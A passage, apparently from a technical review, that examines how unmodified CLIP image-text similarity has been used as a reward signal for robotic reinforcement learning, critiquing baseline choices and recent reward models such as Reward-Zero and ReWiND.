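$$\sum_t \gamma^t \big( r_t + \beta\, H(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)) \big),$$

where $H$ is the entropy, or randomness, of the policy's actions and $\beta$ is a weight called the temperature. Multiplying every reward by the same number now changes which policy is best. Suppose CLIP's score rises from 0.24 at the start to 0.28 for an open drawer. With a temperature of 0.1, the starting value in Luu and colleagues' Meta-World experiments, the agent can earn the same 0.04 per step by raising its entropy by 0.4, without touching the drawer.

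Wang and colleagues used the same learning settings for every reward. Their own reward network could output values from −1 to 1, while raw CLIP scores usually fall in a narrow range, and they don't mention rescaling them. The narrow range may have weakened the CLIP baseline, though SAC usually adjusts its entropy temperature during training. It can't be the whole explanation, because Rocamonde and colleagues also used SAC with a CLIP reward, and their humanoid learned to kneel.

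The choice of encoder also matters. Rocamonde and colleagues got the humanoid to kneel only with the largest of their four encoders. *MVR* used the second-largest for its baseline to match the size of its own video encoder. It also trained a network to reproduce CLIP's scores, so its baseline agent learned from an approximation of CLIP's reward. For the arm tasks, only Shibata and colleagues compared sizes directly. ViT-L/14 did better than ViT-B/32 on five of their six simulated tasks, sometimes by very little, and equally well on the other.

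Some baselines described as CLIP-based use a modified CLIP model. *CLIP-Motion* (2023) compared its reward with Meta-World's default reward and with a CLIP-based goal detector on tasks that included pressing a button, opening a drawer and closing a window. Its image-based reward did better than both. But the CLIP model in the goal detector had been fine-tuned on data collected for the study, so the comparison doesn't measure how well zero-shot CLIP performs.

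Most of these weaknesses may make CLIP look worse than it could, since a better prompt, a larger encoder or a rescaled score might have helped it. The reported failures therefore don't establish the best CLIP can do, but they do show what a user can expect from it without much tuning, and being usable that way was a large part of its appeal.

### Unmodified CLIP in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use unmodified CLIP, but more often as a baseline or a supplement than as an arm's only reward. In *Reward-Zero*, published in March 2026, Zhang and colleagues turn the similarity into a progress signal and add it to a hand-coded reward. With ViT-B/32, $g$ for the goal text and $s_0$ for the first state, the signal is

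$$\Phi(s) = 0.7 \cos\big(E_I(\psi(s)), E_L(g)\big) - 0.3 \cos\big(E_I(\psi(s)), E_I(\psi(s_0))\big).$$

In the ranking test, the final frame scored clearly above the first in all six episodes, but the score rose at every stage in only two. CLIP similarity can often be used to distinguish a finished task from an untouched one, but it is less reliable for the steps between, where a learning agent needs guidance. The results were strongest for large visible changes, such as an opening drawer. In the peg task, the peg was only about 7 pixels wide and fitted inside a single ViT-B/32 patch.

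For training, the reward also includes a bonus that is supposed to switch on near completion:

$$R = r_{\text{base}} + \beta\, \sigma(\Phi)\,(1 + \Delta\Phi), \qquad \sigma(\Phi) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\Phi - 0.7)}} ,$$

where $r_{\text{base}}$ is $\Phi$ or its change since the last step, $\Delta\Phi$ is any increase in $\Phi$, and $\beta$ here is the weight of the bonus. With these default values, the bonus would hardly ever switch on. If a frame has a similarity of 0.28 to the text and 0.9 to the first frame, then $\Phi = 0.196 - 0.27 = -0.074$ and $\sigma(\Phi)$ is about 0.0004. Even a perfect match with the text and no similarity to the first frame would only give $\Phi = 0.7$, where the bonus reaches half its full strength. Zhang and colleagues may have rescaled the scores or chosen a different threshold for training, but the paper doesn't mention either. It is therefore hard to tell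 which part of the reward produced the improvement over PPO with the hand-coded reward alone.

The learning curves for that comparison also come from a four-legged robot walking to a target, not from a robotic arm, so this is a reaching task only in a loose sense. The hand-coded reward already guided the robot toward the target.

Some recent reward models no longer build on CLIP or use it for comparison. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) compares its reward model with LIV, two video-language models and Gemini, but not with plain CLIP. The model builds on DINOv2, an image encoder trained without text, and a separate text encoder. It learns to predict how much of a task the robot has completed, using about five demonstrations for each of 15 to 20 tasks and a large public collection of robot recordings.

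ReWiND teaches its reward model about failure by playing part of a successful video backwards. A robot that has just grasped a cup then appears to let go of it, and the model learns to lower its estimate of progress. CLIP scores each frame separately and never learns from such sequences. ReWiND tested its rewards in Meta-World on 17 tasks that were absent from the robot's demonstrations but visually similar to the training tasks. The paper reports twice the success of the baselines in simulation and a fivefold improvement of a pretrained policy on a real two-armed robot.

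Unlike unmodified CLIP, this model needs robot data, and it still isn't the only source of reward. During online training, the robot also receives a bonus each time it succeeds, and a human supervisor judged success in these experiments.
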